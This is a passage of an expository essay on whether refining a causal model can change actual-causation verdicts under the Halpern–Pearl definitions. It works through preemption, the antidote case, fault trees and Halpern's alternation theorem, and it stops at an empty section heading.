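# Can a finer description change what caused what? The stability of causal judgements under refinement of the model

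## What is a causal model, and what counts as refining one?

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one causes the other, as when a dropped match starts a forest fire. Philosophers also call it token causation, and contrast it with general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Much of the formal work on it since 2001 uses causal models, which describe a situation with variables and equations linking them. A theory of actual causation identifies the causes in such a model. Its results are therefore relative to the model's description of the situation, and another model can describe the same situation in more or less detail.

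Suppose a hiker drops a lit match in a dry forest during a thunderstorm, lightning strikes the same spot, and the forest burns down. Either the match or the lightning alone would have been enough. On this description, it would be odd to call one a cause of the fire and not the other. An investigator then adds that the lightning had already set the kindling alight when the match landed, so the match never lit anything. The match now looks like a backup rather than a cause. Yet the first description seems to have omitted a detail without saying anything false. Can a more detailed description, or merely a different choice of variables, turn a cause into a non-cause or the reverse? If so, what does that mean for claims about what caused what?

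### Variables, equations and interventions

Leave the lightning aside for the moment. Three variables are enough for a simple fire. Match is 1 if the hiker drops a lit match and 0 if not; Oxygen is 1 if there is enough oxygen for burning and 0 if not; Fire is 1 if the forest burns and 0 if not. One structural equation links them:

Fire = min(Match, Oxygen)

The forest burns only if Match and Oxygen are both 1. A structural equation works in one direction only, like an assignment in a programming language. The values of Match and Oxygen fix the value of Fire, but if the fire starts some other way, it does not follow that anyone dropped a match.

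Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables get theirs from the equations. A context is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the context and the equations together fix the value of every variable. Some authors treat Match and Oxygen as exogenous. In the Halpern–Pearl framework, which the next part describes, only endogenous variables can be causes, so Match and Oxygen are endogenous and a further exogenous variable, U, sets them both. In the context U = (1, 1), there is a dropped match, oxygen, and a fire.

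An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where the flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it sets the flame directly, regardless of the gas level and the igniter, but how the meat cooks still depends on the flame. The notation (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ means that φ is true in model M and context u after an intervention sets X to x.

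We call X = x a but-for cause of φ if both actually happened and there is some other value x′ for which (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ. Setting Match to 0 makes Fire 0, so the dropped match is a but-for cause of the fire, and the oxygen is one for the same reason.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that defining causes with equations that already carry causal information isn't circular, because the equations describe the results of every possible intervention, regardless of what actually happened. The equation for Fire would be the same if nobody had ever dropped a match, so it can't by itself determine what caused this fire. Halpern and Hitchcock also hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective and that no set is uniquely right, but that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations among them are correct.

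### The Halpern–Pearl definition in three versions

In the first, less detailed description of the thunderstorm, the equation is Fire = max(Match, Lightning), with Match and Lightning both equal to 1. Either one would have burned the forest without the other, so neither is a but-for cause of the fire.

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair, which was to look for dependence under some hypothetical setting of the other variables. That setting, together with the alternative value of the cause, is called the witness. The Halpern-Pearl (HP) definition now has an original (2001), an updated (2005) and a modified (2015) version. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) sets out all three side by side. They share their first and third clauses. Let X be one or more endogenous variables and φ the effect.

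- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the effect both happened.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this clause, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire.

The versions part ways over AC2. In the original version it has two halves. There must be a division of the endogenous variables into two sets Z and W, with X in Z, and there must be values x′ for X and w for W, such that:

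- AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ
- AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z gives the actual values of those variables.

The first half requires that, with W set to w, changing X makes the effect go away. The second half requires that the effect come back when X returns to its actual value, even if we also set any of the variables in Z to their actual values. This rules out cases where setting W to w removes the effect by itself.

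The updated version makes the second half stricter. For every subset W′ of W, the effect must return when W′ is set to its hypothetical values and the rest of W follows its own equations: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z]φ for all W′ and all Z′.

The modified version keeps AC2(a) but allows W to be held only at its actual values. This makes AC2(b) unnecessary, because setting X back to x with everything else held at its actual values restores what happened.

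| Version | Values allowed for W | Settings under which φ must hold once X is back at x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original (2001) | Any | All of W at w, plus any part of Z at its actual values |
| Updated (2005) | Any | Any part of W at w, plus any part of Z at its actual values |
| Modified (2015) | Actual values only | No extra test; φ holds automatically |

If we put Lightning in W and set it to 0 in the coarse thunderstorm model, Fire depends only on Match. The match is therefore a cause under the original and updated versions, and by the same argument so is the lightning. Under the modified version, we can't set Lightning to 0, because its actual value was 1. The cause is instead Match = 1 and Lightning = 1 together, and each event is only part of a cause. Halpern suggests that parts of causes in the modified version correspond to causes in the other two.

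The original and updated definitions give different answers in a case from Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded for him, or if C fires one that he loaded himself, so D = max(min(A, B), C). In fact A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Under the original definition, A's loading caused the death, because the death depends on A when W = {B, C} and we set B to 1 and C to 0. The updated definition also requires the death to occur when only C moves to its hypothetical value and B stays at its actual value, 0. The prisoner then survives, so A's loading is not a cause. The modified definition gives the same answer more quickly, because the death doesn't depend on A whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

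The three versions often agree. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all of them, and that anything that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two. He also concedes that he has no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. He thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

### Ways of adding detail

One way to refine a model is to put a new variable between the cause and the effect. Suppose the match lights the kindling and the kindling lights the forest. The single equation becomes two: Kindling = min(Match, Oxygen) and Fire = Kindling. A direct cause of Fire is a variable that still makes a difference to Fire when every other variable is held fixed. As the philosopher McDonald points out in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, a variable fully inserted between a cause and its effect screens off that difference,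 so Match is no longer a direct cause. This change shouldn't worry anyone, because "direct" was only ever meant relative to a set of variables. The dropped match is still a but-for cause of the fire.

A modeller can also add a background factor. The equation Fire = Match omits oxygen but is correct as long as oxygen is present, because modellers assume that the things they leave out stay at values that make the equations work. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow (2018) discusses two such models of a struck match, one with oxygen and one without, and counts both as correct, though the one with oxygen contains strictly more information. Adding oxygen doesn't change whether the match counts as a cause, but it introduces another candidate cause, which passes the but-for test. Few people would name oxygen as the cause of a forest fire, and some theories explain this by normality,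 a ranking of situations by how typical they are.

A model can also gain detail by dividing a variable's values more finely. Halpern and Hitchcock reserve the word "refinement" for this. In their usage, X′ refines X if each value x of X corresponds to a set of values of X′, so that X = x exactly when X′ falls in that set. Their example is a homeowner with a stuck front door. If the only question is whether the door opens, two values are enough (a solid push, no solid push). If the house also has a sensitive alarm that any push will trip, the variable needs three values (no push, a normal push, a solid push), because a normal push sets off the alarm without opening the door.

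Widening a variable's range is slightly different from dividing its existing values, though the two are easy to confuse. Halpern and Hitchcock also describe soldiers who obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict. Variables with only the values "orders a march" and "gives no order" can't represent a conflict, so the modeller adds a value for "gives some other order". This adds a possibility that the old variable left out, whereas the three-valued push only divides possibilities that were already there.

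A second variable should not record the force of the push, because the values of different variables must not be logically tied to one another. If one variable stands for Martha saying hello and another for Martha saying hello loudly, an intervention could set the first to "no" and the second to "yes", which is impossible. The values of a single variable must be mutually exclusive, so a modeller may have to replace one variable with several. McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* describes two lamps on one switch, with lamp 1 lit when the switch is up and lamp 2 lit when it is down. Because there is only one movable piece of copper, exactly one lamp is on at any time, and a single two-valued variable covers both. If the modeller allows for a second piece of copper, both lamps could be on together, and each needs its own variable. Moves to a lower level of description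 often have this form, replacing one large variable with many small ones. An abstraction is a mapping from the detailed model back to the coarse one.

### Recoding is not refinement

A change of variables can change the causal verdict even when it adds no detail. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, simplifies an example that the philosopher Ned Hall gave in 2007. The model has four variables, A, B, D and E, with B = A and E = D, and in the actual context A and D are both 1. Here A = 1 causes B = 1, and D = 1 has nothing to do with B. We can replace A with a new variable X, which is 1 when A and D agree and 0 when they differ. This loses no information, because X and D together determine A. The equation for B now makes B = 1 if and only if X = D. In this model D = 1 is a but-for cause of B = 1, because if D were 0 and X stayed at 1, B would be 0.

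The problem arises from what an intervention holds fixed. Setting D to 0 leaves A unchanged in the first model, but in the second it leaves X unchanged, so A has to change with D to keep "A and D agree" true. The two models contain the same information about what happened but differ in which things can vary separately.

Hall called the result "plainly silly". Halpern thinks it is silly only to someone who already pictures the world as the first model describes it, and he offers a story that fits the second. Pollsters want to record whether Betty and Edward prefer the Democrats, but nobody talks to Betty. One informant reports Edward's preference, and another knows only that the two have the same preference. The vote tabulator works out Betty's preference from these reports, so the report about Edward does seem to be a cause of what the tabulator records for Betty. This is a fair defence of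 the second model as a model of some situation, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally good for the same situation, because different people find out different things in Halpern's two stories.

### Conservative extensions, and how to take a variable out

Without some restriction on what counts as refinement, added detail can trivially change a causal verdict. For example, we could add an Embers variable to the simple fire model, with Embers = Match, and let the forest burn whenever the embers glow, with or without oxygen. This gives the match a new route to the fire, but it contradicts the old model, in which a match without oxygen lit nothing. Halpern compares legitimate refinement to looking through a better magnifying glass, which may reveal new variables but should not change the results of any setting of the old ones.

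His definition makes this exact. M′ is a conservative extension of M if the two have the same exogenous variables, if every endogenous variable of M is also in M′, and if for every context u, every endogenous variable X of M, and every setting w of the set W of all the other endogenous variables of M,

(M, u) ⊨ [W ← w](X = x) if and only if (M′, u) ⊨ [W ← w](X = x).

Inserting Kindling passes this test, but adding Embers fails it. Oxygen passes if it is added as an endogenous variable that equals 1 in every context the old model allowed, but fails if it is added as an exogenous variable, because the two models must have the same exogenous variables. Splitting a variable's values or replacing one variable with several falls outside the definition, because the old variables must stay unchanged.

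Halpern proves that a conservative extension preserves the truth of every causal formula that mentions only variables from the original model. But-for causes therefore remain causes. For example, the claim that Fire would have been 0 had Match been 0 mentions only those variables, so it stays true in every conservative extension. By the agreement result above, the match then remains a cause under all three versions of the HP definition.

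Verdicts can change only where causation doesn't show up as but-for dependence. A new variable may join W and supply a new witness for AC2. Under the original and updated versions it may also join Z, and an old witness can then fail because AC2(b) must also hold when the new variable is set to its actual value. The modified version has no AC2(b), so a single event that counts as a cause under it keeps its old witness, and therefore its status, in every conservative extension. An event that was only part of a joint cause can lose its status, because the joint cause is no longer minimal once one of the event's partners becomes a cause on its own.

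Refinement can also be reversed by removing variables, and Gallow gives rules for this. An exogenous variable is replaced by its actual value wherever it appears. Gallow treats factors such as Oxygen as exogenous, so with oxygen present, Fire = min(Match, Oxygen) becomes Fire = min(Match, 1), which is equivalent to Fire = Match. An endogenous variable is replaced by the right-hand side of its own equation. Removing Kindling from Kindling = Match and Fire = Kindling therefore leaves Fire = Match.

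This doesn't always leave a correct model. If there had been no oxygen, substitution would give Fire = min(Match, 0), which is 0 whatever the hiker does, and the new model would wrongly make the fire independent of the match. Gallow therefore requires that after the removal every endogenous variable can still take each of its values. To be removed, an endogenous variable must also have a single parent (a variable's parents are the variables in its equation) and at most one child, and the parent must have no arrow straight to the child.

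The need for that condition shows in the thunderstorm. The investigator's detailed description has a variable Lights, for the match setting the kindling alight, which happens only if the lightning hasn't done so already:

Lights = min(Match, 1 − Lightning)
Fire = max(Lightning, Lights)

Substituting the first equation into the second and simplifying gives Fire = max(Match, Lightning), the coarse model in which match and lightning have the same role. By Halpern's definition, the detailed model is a conservative extension of the coarse one. Gallow rejects this kind of removal. Lights has two parents, and removing it leaves a model that represents match and lightning as working along separate paths, when in fact one of them cut off the other. By his standard, the first description of the storm not only left something out but also got the causal structure wrong.

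### Woodward's sense of "stability"

The word "stability" already has another use in the study of causation. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, uses it for whether a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, who therefore can't read. In that society there is a causal route from skin colour to illiteracy, but it would vanish if other people behaved differently.

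Stability in Woodward's sense concerns whether a causal relationship holds in different circumstances, whereas refinement changes only the description. Either kind of instability can occur without the other. A dropped match causes a fire only where there is oxygen, so the relationship is unstable in Woodward's sense with respect to oxygen. Yet the match still counts as a cause of this fire after Oxygen is added to the model. In the thunderstorm example, the weather, the match and the forest stay the same, but the match's status as a cause is in doubt once the investigator adds a line to the report.

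## How can one added variable turn a cause into a non-cause?

Philosophers usually tell the thunderstorm story with rocks. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's didn't. Yet Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because the bottle would have shattered without it. The story comes from Ned Hall and is the standard example of preemption, in which one process brings about the effect and cuts off a backup that would have done so.

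### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The coarse model has three endogenous variables. ST is 1 if Suzy throws, BT is 1 if Billy throws, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters. In the actual context both children throw.

BS = ST ∨ BT

The signs ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". For variables with values 0 and 1, they are equivalent to max, min and "1 minus".

Swapping Suzy and Billy leaves the equation unchanged, so no definition that uses only this model could distinguish their throws. Apart from the names, this is the coarse thunderstorm model, so the verdicts are the same. Each throw is a cause under the updated HP definition, while under the modified HP definition the only cause is the two throws together.

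These would be sensible answers if the two rocks had landed at the same moment. As Halpern and Hitchcock point out, the coarse model fits that story just as well as the one in which Suzy's rock arrives first. The usual remedy is to add SH, for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, and BH, for Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact:

SH = ST
BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
BS = SH ∨ BH

Now SH is 1, BH is 0 and BS is 1. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives back BS = ST ∨ BT, so the new model is a conservative extension of the old one.

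Under the updated definition, we show that Suzy's throw is a cause by putting BT in W and setting it to 0. If she doesn't throw, nothing hits the bottle. If she does, her rock hits the bottle and it shatters, whichever other variables we return to their actual values.

The matching argument for Billy sets ST to 0. Whether the bottle shatters then depends on Billy's throw, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) must hold even when BH, which is in Z, is set back to its actual value of 0. With ST and BH both at 0, nothing hits the bottle, so AC2(b) fails.

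No other witness makes Billy's throw a cause. If BH is in W, its value is fixed, and his throw can't affect the bottle any other way. If BH is in Z, his throw matters only when SH is 0, and returning BH to 0 then leaves the bottle whole. Halpern notes that this result depends on AC2(b) covering every subset of Z. If we had to return all of Z to its actual values at once, SH would go back to 1, the bottle would shatter, and Billy's throw would count as a cause.

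Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw is now a cause by itself, because the bottle survives if we hold BH at 0 and set ST to 0. Billy's throw isn't, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does. It isn't part of a larger cause either, because any set of changes that saves the bottle must include ST or SH. Each of those is a cause by itself, so a set that also included Billy's throw would not be minimal.

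Adding BH alone is enough to change the verdict. We could leave out SH and write BH = BT ∧ ¬ST and BS = ST ∨ BH, and the verdicts on the two throws would be the same. The investigator's equations for the thunderstorm are the same as these, with the lightning in place of Suzy's throw and the match in place of Billy's. Once the variable corresponding to BH is added, the match is no longer a cause or part of one.

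The witness for Suzy under the modified definition, though, is a strange situation in which she doesn't throw, Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle, and his rock doesn't hit. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), which uses the same five variables and the same witness, concedes that fixing variables this way seems ad hoc at first, but defends the method as useful elsewhere. Suppose gender affects both salary and reliability, and these affect whether someone repays a loan. To isolate the effect of gender through salary, we vary gender and hold reliability at its actual value. Holding BH at 0 likewise isolates the route from Suzy's throw through her own rock.

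Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model of a preemption case needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. They compare this to a trial in which A and B both shot at C. A lawyer who wants to show that A's bullet killed C might present evidence that it entered from the left, whereas B's would have entered from the right.

The added variable also has to allow the right possibilities. If a modeller uses a single variable H, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does, then a rock hits whichever value H takes, and there is no setting in which the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Using a separate variable for each rock's hit avoids this because both rocks can then hit, or neither. Halpern says that a model with a separate variable for whether the bottle has shattered at each moment gives the same verdicts.

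Most added variables don't turn a cause into a non-cause. Adding a small brush fire between the match and the forest fire still leaves two paths to the forest fire, one from the match and one from the lightning. Adding SH and BH, however, creates a third path, from Suzy's throw through her rock's hit to Billy's miss. In 2011, Halpern and Hitchcock suggested that added variables change causal judgements only when they change the layout of paths, but they offered this as an intuition and asked for a theorem.

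### An antidote that met no poison

An assassin has poison for a victim's coffee but has a change of heart and leaves it out. A bodyguard puts in an antidote, which would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Did the antidote cause the survival? Most people say no. Let A be 1 if the assassin does *not* add poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives:

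VS = A ∨ B

This is the coarse rock-throwing equation with new labels, and both A and B are 1. The antidote is therefore a cause under the updated definition, where the witness is the case in which the assassin adds the poison. Under the modified definition, the antidote and the assassin's restraint form a joint cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), call this the problem of isomorphism. When a match and lightning could each have burned the forest and neither cut the other off, it seems right to count both as causes. The equation for the fire has the same form as the one for the coffee, so any account that uses only the equations must treat the antidote like the match. They conclude that actual causation depends on more than the equations, and they propose adding normality. People don't typically put poison in coffee, so the witness is less normal than what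 actually happened, and their revised definition excludes that witness.

Halpern later argued that an additional variable is arguably a better solution here. Let PN be 1 if a chemical reaction neutralises the poison:

PN = ¬A ∧ B
VS = A ∨ PN

There was no poison, so PN is 0. The antidote now plays the role of Billy's throw and PN that of BH, so the same calculation rules out the antidote as a cause under both definitions. This fits the natural explanation that an antidote saves someone only if it neutralises some poison. It also avoids a worry Halpern raises about normality. In a society where poisoning was common, the witness would no longer be abnormal, but the chemistry in this cup would be the same.

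Adding PN solves only half of the problem, however. The assassin's restraint now plays the role that Suzy's throw did, so it is a cause of the survival under both definitions. Under the modified definition it is now a cause by itself, whereas before it was only part of one. Halpern observes that most people don't regard the restraint as a cause either.

In a related case from *Graded Causation and Defaults*, adding PN does not turn the cause into a non-cause. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first adds an antidote, and the second adds poison only after seeing that the antidote is in. The victim survives. Most people, "although by no means all", judge that the antidote didn't cause the survival, because without it there would have been no poison. Here the reaction took place, so PN is 1. If we hold the poison in the cup and take away the antidote, the victim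 dies, with or without PN in the model. The antidote therefore remains a cause under all three versions. Halpern appeals to normality instead, because the witness requires the second bodyguard to poison a drink that has no antidote in it, which contradicts the plan.

### One equation, two stories

When the HP definition seems to give the wrong answer, Halpern's general method is to look for a second story with the same variables, equation and actual values in which that answer would be right. If there is one, the problem is in the model, which leaves out whatever distinguishes the two stories.

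One of his examples comes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A bulb C has two possible power sources, A and B, and a switch S. When S is 0 the bulb runs on A, and when S is 1 it runs on B:

C = (¬S ∧ A) ∨ (S ∧ B)

Both sources are present, the switch S is at 1 and the bulb is lit. Source A isn't connected, so it shouldn't count as a cause. The updated definition still counts it as one, because the bulb depends on A if we set S to 0.

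In the second story, B is the switch. When B is 1, either A or S is enough to light the bulb. When B is 0, the bulb lights only if A is 1 and S is 0. Written out, this gives

C = (B ∧ (A ∨ S)) ∨ (¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬S)

which is logically equivalent to the first equation. But now A and S are like a match and lightning that could each have burned the forest, and Halpern finds it quite reasonable to call A a cause.

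He separates the stories by adding two variables to each. In the first, D = ¬S ∧ A and E = S ∧ B stand for the two ways of lighting the bulb, and C = D ∨ E. A can affect the bulb only through D, which is actually 0, so A stops being a cause. In the second, the added variables are the two bracketed parts of the longer equation, and A remains a cause.

The philosopher Brad Weslake gives the example of a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if and only if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are at −1. Under the updated definition, A's position is a cause of the lamp being on, even though A seems irrelevant because B and C already match. This is because if B were moved to 1 and C stayed at −1, the lamp would be on with A at 1 but off with A at 0.

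In Halpern's alternative, the lamp is on if and only if at least one of the three positions has no switch in it. With three switches and three positions, this is equivalent to at least two switches sharing a position. In the actual setting, no switch is at 0. If A had been at 0, the lamp would still have been on, but the reason would have been that no switch was at 1. A's position therefore affects *why* the lamp is on. Adding variables for whether each position is empty makes A a cause, while adding variables for whether each position has at least two switches makes A a non-cause.

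The argument is valid, because if two situations share a model and a context but differ in what caused what, then the causal facts depend on something outside that model. But the premise that they do differ is open to doubt. It is hard to deny for the rocks, since anyone can see the difference between rocks that land one after the other and rocks that land together. The coarse model has a conservative extension for each case. With BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, Billy's throw isn't a cause, and with BH = BT, it is one under the updated definition. The two lamps are less convincing. "Two switches match" and "one position is empty" are true in exactly the same settings, so someone could reasonably say that Halpern has described the same lamp in two ways.

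The modified definition also reduces the need for extra variables. In Weslake's lamp, it doesn't let us move switch B to 1, because B's actual value is −1. B and C are but-for causes, and A is neither a cause nor part of one, which is the right answer for the original story. To make A a cause in the second story, we still have to add the variables for empty positions.

Halpern says that the modified definition also handles Spohn's bulb without added variables. This is true only if we ask about whole causes. Changing A and S to 0 together turns the bulb off, but changing either alone doesn't, so A = 1 and S = 1 form a joint cause. This result fits the second story but not the first, where A was disconnected and shouldn't be part of any cause. Adding D and E fixes this too, because S then becomes a cause by itself.

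### Can a modeller add whatever variable gives the right answer?

Halpern calls variables such as D and E "structuring" variables, because they help someone organise a causal story. He concedes that they may have no physical counterpart. One could build Spohn's first circuit from two batteries, a switch and a bulb, with no component corresponding to D or E. An obvious objection is that if the added variables are only ways of thinking about the circuit, a modeller can decide on the verdict first and then choose variables that produce it.

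He replies that an added variable is more than a definition. If D were just shorthand for "A is 1 and S is 0", nobody could set D to 0 while A was 1 and S was 0. A modeller who adds D to the model is committed to this being possible. In the real circuit, this intervention might correspond to a faulty connection on the left side of the switch. The two stories have the same equation for C, so they differ in substance only through such interventions.

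This is a good reply where it applies, because it turns a choice of words into a question about which things could fail independently of each other. But it is hard to reconcile with Halpern's concession. If D = 0 means a faulty connection, then D does have a physical counterpart, and if nothing would count as setting D to 0, the commitment has no content.

A variable can pass the test without describing a physical part. In an example from Glymour and colleagues, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first differs, the first voter's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes. With variables only for the votes and the outcome, all five votes, including the three against, are causes under the updated definition. Halpern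 adds a variable for each rule, recording whether it applied and what result it gave, and then only the first two votes are causes. The ranchers could suspend a rule without changing anyone's vote, so an intervention on these variables is easy to imagine.

The forest fire, in which the match and the lightning each suffice and neither cuts off the other, is a harder test. Comparing the three definitions, Halpern adds a variable for the match acting without lightning, MatchAlone = Match ∧ ¬Lightning, and replaces the equation for the fire with Fire = Lightning ∨ MatchAlone. By symmetry, one could do the same for the lightning. He also considers adding three variables, for the match alone, the lightning alone, and both. All of these models are conservative extensions of Fire = Match ∨ Lightning.

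| Variables added | Causes under the updated definition | Causes under the modified definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Match; lightning | Only the two together |
| Match alone | Lightning | Lightning |
| Lightning alone | Match | Match |
| Match alone, lightning alone, both | Match; lightning | Match; lightning |

An arsonist's lawyer could use the model in the second row to argue that the match did not cause the fire. Halpern calls this sensitivity to the choice of variables a feature. In his view, someone who adds only MatchAlone cares about just one aspect of how the fire started, whether it was due to the lightning, and the match is irrelevant to that.

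That is hard to accept as an answer to what caused the fire. The equation for MatchAlone has the same form as the equation for Billy's rock, but the two are true for different reasons. BH = BT ∧ ¬ST is a claim about the flight of two rocks, and a slow-motion film could refute it. MatchAlone = Match ∧ ¬Lightning is true by definition, whatever the flames did. Halpern's requirement about interventions gives a reason to reject MatchAlone. The obvious way to stop the match from starting a fire is to keep the kindling beneath it from catching, but in this story that kindling catches whenever someone drops the match, with or without lightning. A variable for the kindling catching would have the equation Kindling = Match, and the match would keep its old status.

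In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl had already answered the charge that such results come from "undisciplined freedom to tinker with the model". Their example was soldiers who receive the same order from a sergeant and a major. Different models of how the corporal pays attention to the two officers give different causes. Halpern and Pearl replied that each model represents a legitimate interpretation of the story. This is plausible for the soldiers, because the story doesn't say how the corporal's attention works, but it helps less once the facts are settled and only the modeller's interests differ. Halpern warns that people can abuse the choice of variables. His main advice is to include variables that describe the mechanism, which begins to address the question of which models are fit to settle a causal dispute.

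### The fish doorbell

Engineers meet the same effect in fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to combinations of component failures through AND and OR gates. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, translate these diagrams into causal models. Their running example is a lock in Utrecht with an underwater camera. Members of the public watch online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see fish waiting, and the lock operator can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open (LF) if the electricity fails (EF), or if the public (PF) and the operator (OF) both fail to act:

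LF = EF ∨ (PF ∧ OF)

One day the electricity fails (EF = 1) and the public misses the fish (PF = 1), but the operator is alert (OF = 0). Under the original HP definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock staying shut (LF = 1), because the outcome depends on the public when EF is set to 0 and OF to 1. A finer model adds an intermediate variable for the failure of the whole alert system, AF = PF ∧ OF, with LF = EF ∨ AF. AF was actually 0, and if it is returned to that value while EF is 0 and OF is 1, the lock would open even though the public failed. That setting is therefore no longer a valid witness, and the public's failure is no longer a cause.

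This is Hopkins and Pearl's prisoner case with the variables renamed. The public's failure corresponds to A loading B's gun, and the operator's failure corresponds to B firing it. Even without AF, the updated definition does not count the public's failure as a cause, so adding AF makes no difference under that definition.

Halpern proved that whenever an event is a cause under the original definition but not under the updated one, some conservative extension makes it a non-cause under the original definition too. The proof adds one variable for each witness. The variable is 1 when the candidate cause has its actual value and the variables in W have the witness's values, and it affects the outcome only when an intervention gives it a value that its own equation wouldn't. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the added variable stands for anything. For the prisoner, the constructed variable matches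 "A loads and B shoots", except that it is 0 when C shoots as well. Halpern admits that this looks strange.

Intermediate variables are usually easier to justify in fault trees. Caltais and colleagues accept that two trees with identical failure behaviour can have different actual causes, and like Halpern they call this a feature. A gate represents a real event or subsystem, which might fail even when none of its listed inputs has, because the engineers overlooked something. Intervening on the gate represents that possibility.

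They also prove that under the modified definition the verdicts on component failures depend only on which combinations of failures bring the system down, so rearranging the gates without changing those combinations leaves the verdicts the same. The fault trees differ from the rock example, where an added variable did change the modified verdicts, because they contain no "not". Repairing a component can never make a gate fail, so a gate that is at 0 would stay at 0 anyway, and holding it there has no effect. In the rock example, BH would rise from 0 to 1 if Suzy didn't throw, and holding it at 0 makes her throw a cause by itself.

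## Can the answer keep changing as more variables are added?

In the rock-throwing story, extra variables turned Billy's throw from a cause into a non-cause. Halpern and Hitchcock left open whether a further variable could turn it back into a cause, and another reverse the verdict again. They imagined an infinite sequence of models, each with one more variable than the last, in which fixing the newest variable at 1 gives back the previous model. If the verdict kept alternating along the sequence, a lawyer should be able to object to anyone who used, say, the seventh model to prove causation. If the verdict stopped changing at some model, we would have a strong reason to accept that model as detailed enough.

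Halpern later proved that the answer can alternate forever under the updated HP definition, even when each model is a conservative extension of the one before. His theorem gives a sequence of models M0, M1, M2, ... and a context in which A = 1 is a cause of B = 1 in all the odd-numbered models but none of the even-numbered ones.

### The first three models

We can build the start of such a sequence with one exogenous variable, U, and the context U = 1. The expression X1 ↔ Y1 equals 1 when X1 and Y1 have the same value and 0 when they differ.

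M0: A = U, B = U
M1: A = U, X1 = U, B = U ∧ (A ∨ X1)
M2: A = U, X1 = U, Y1 = X1, B = U ∧ (A ∨ X1) ∧ (X1 ↔ Y1)

In this context every variable is 1. Each model is a conservative extension of the one before. In M1, X1 equals U unless someone intervenes on it, so B equals U whatever happens to A, just as in M0. In M2, Y1 copies X1 unless someone intervenes on Y1, so X1 and Y1 match and B behaves as it did in M1.

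In M0, A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1, because B takes no notice of A.

In M1, A = 1 is a cause of B = 1. With X1 in W and set to 0, B is 0 if A is 0, so AC2(a) holds. If A returns to 1, B is 1 whether X1 stays at 0 or returns to its actual value, so AC2(b) holds too.

The same witness fails in M2. With X1 at 0, Y1 drops to 0 as well, and B still depends on A. But Y1 now belongs to Z, so AC2(b) must also hold when we return Y1 to its actual value of 1. X1 and Y1 then differ, and B is 0 even though A is 1.

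Putting X1 and Y1 in W and setting both to 0 avoids that test, because Y1 is no longer in Z. AC2(a) holds again. But the updated definition also requires B to be 1 when only some of the variables in W are set to these values. If we set Y1 to 0 and let X1 follow its own equation, X1 is 1. The two then differ, so B is 0 and the requirement fails.

No other witness works either. While X1 and Y1 are both 1, B doesn't depend on A, so a witness has to change at least one of them. The remaining ways of doing this make X1 and Y1 unequal from the start, so B is 0 whatever A is. So A = 1 is not a cause in M2.

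The next two models repeat the pattern. M3 adds X2 = U and replaces A ∨ X1 with A ∨ (X1 ∧ X2). Setting X2 to 0 makes B depend on A again while X1 and Y1 still match, so A = 1 is once more a cause. M4 adds Y2 = X2 and requires X2 and Y2 to match as well, which removes the new witness. We can keep adding pairs indefinitely.

The match between X1 and Y1 is artificial, but the coffee story gives the alternation a plot, and Halpern himself discusses the theorem in terms of a bodyguard and a series of assassins. Let A be the bodyguard's antidote, B the victim's survival, and X1 the first assassin's decision not to use poison. At first nobody has thought of an assassin, and the antidote looks irrelevant. Adding X1 gives the coffee equation and makes the antidote a cause. Instead of Y1, we then add the neutralisation variable from before, N1 = A ∧ ¬X1, with B = U ∧ (X1 ∨ N1), and the antidote stops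 being a cause. Now suppose that a second assassin might have used a second poison that the same antidote would neutralise:

B = U ∧ (X1 ∨ N1) ∧ (X2 ∨ A)

The antidote is a cause again until someone adds N2 for the second reaction. This version also alternates under the original definition. The version with Y1 does not, because the original definition does not require checking what happens when only part of W changes, so A = 1 remains a cause in M2.

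### What the modified definition does with the same models

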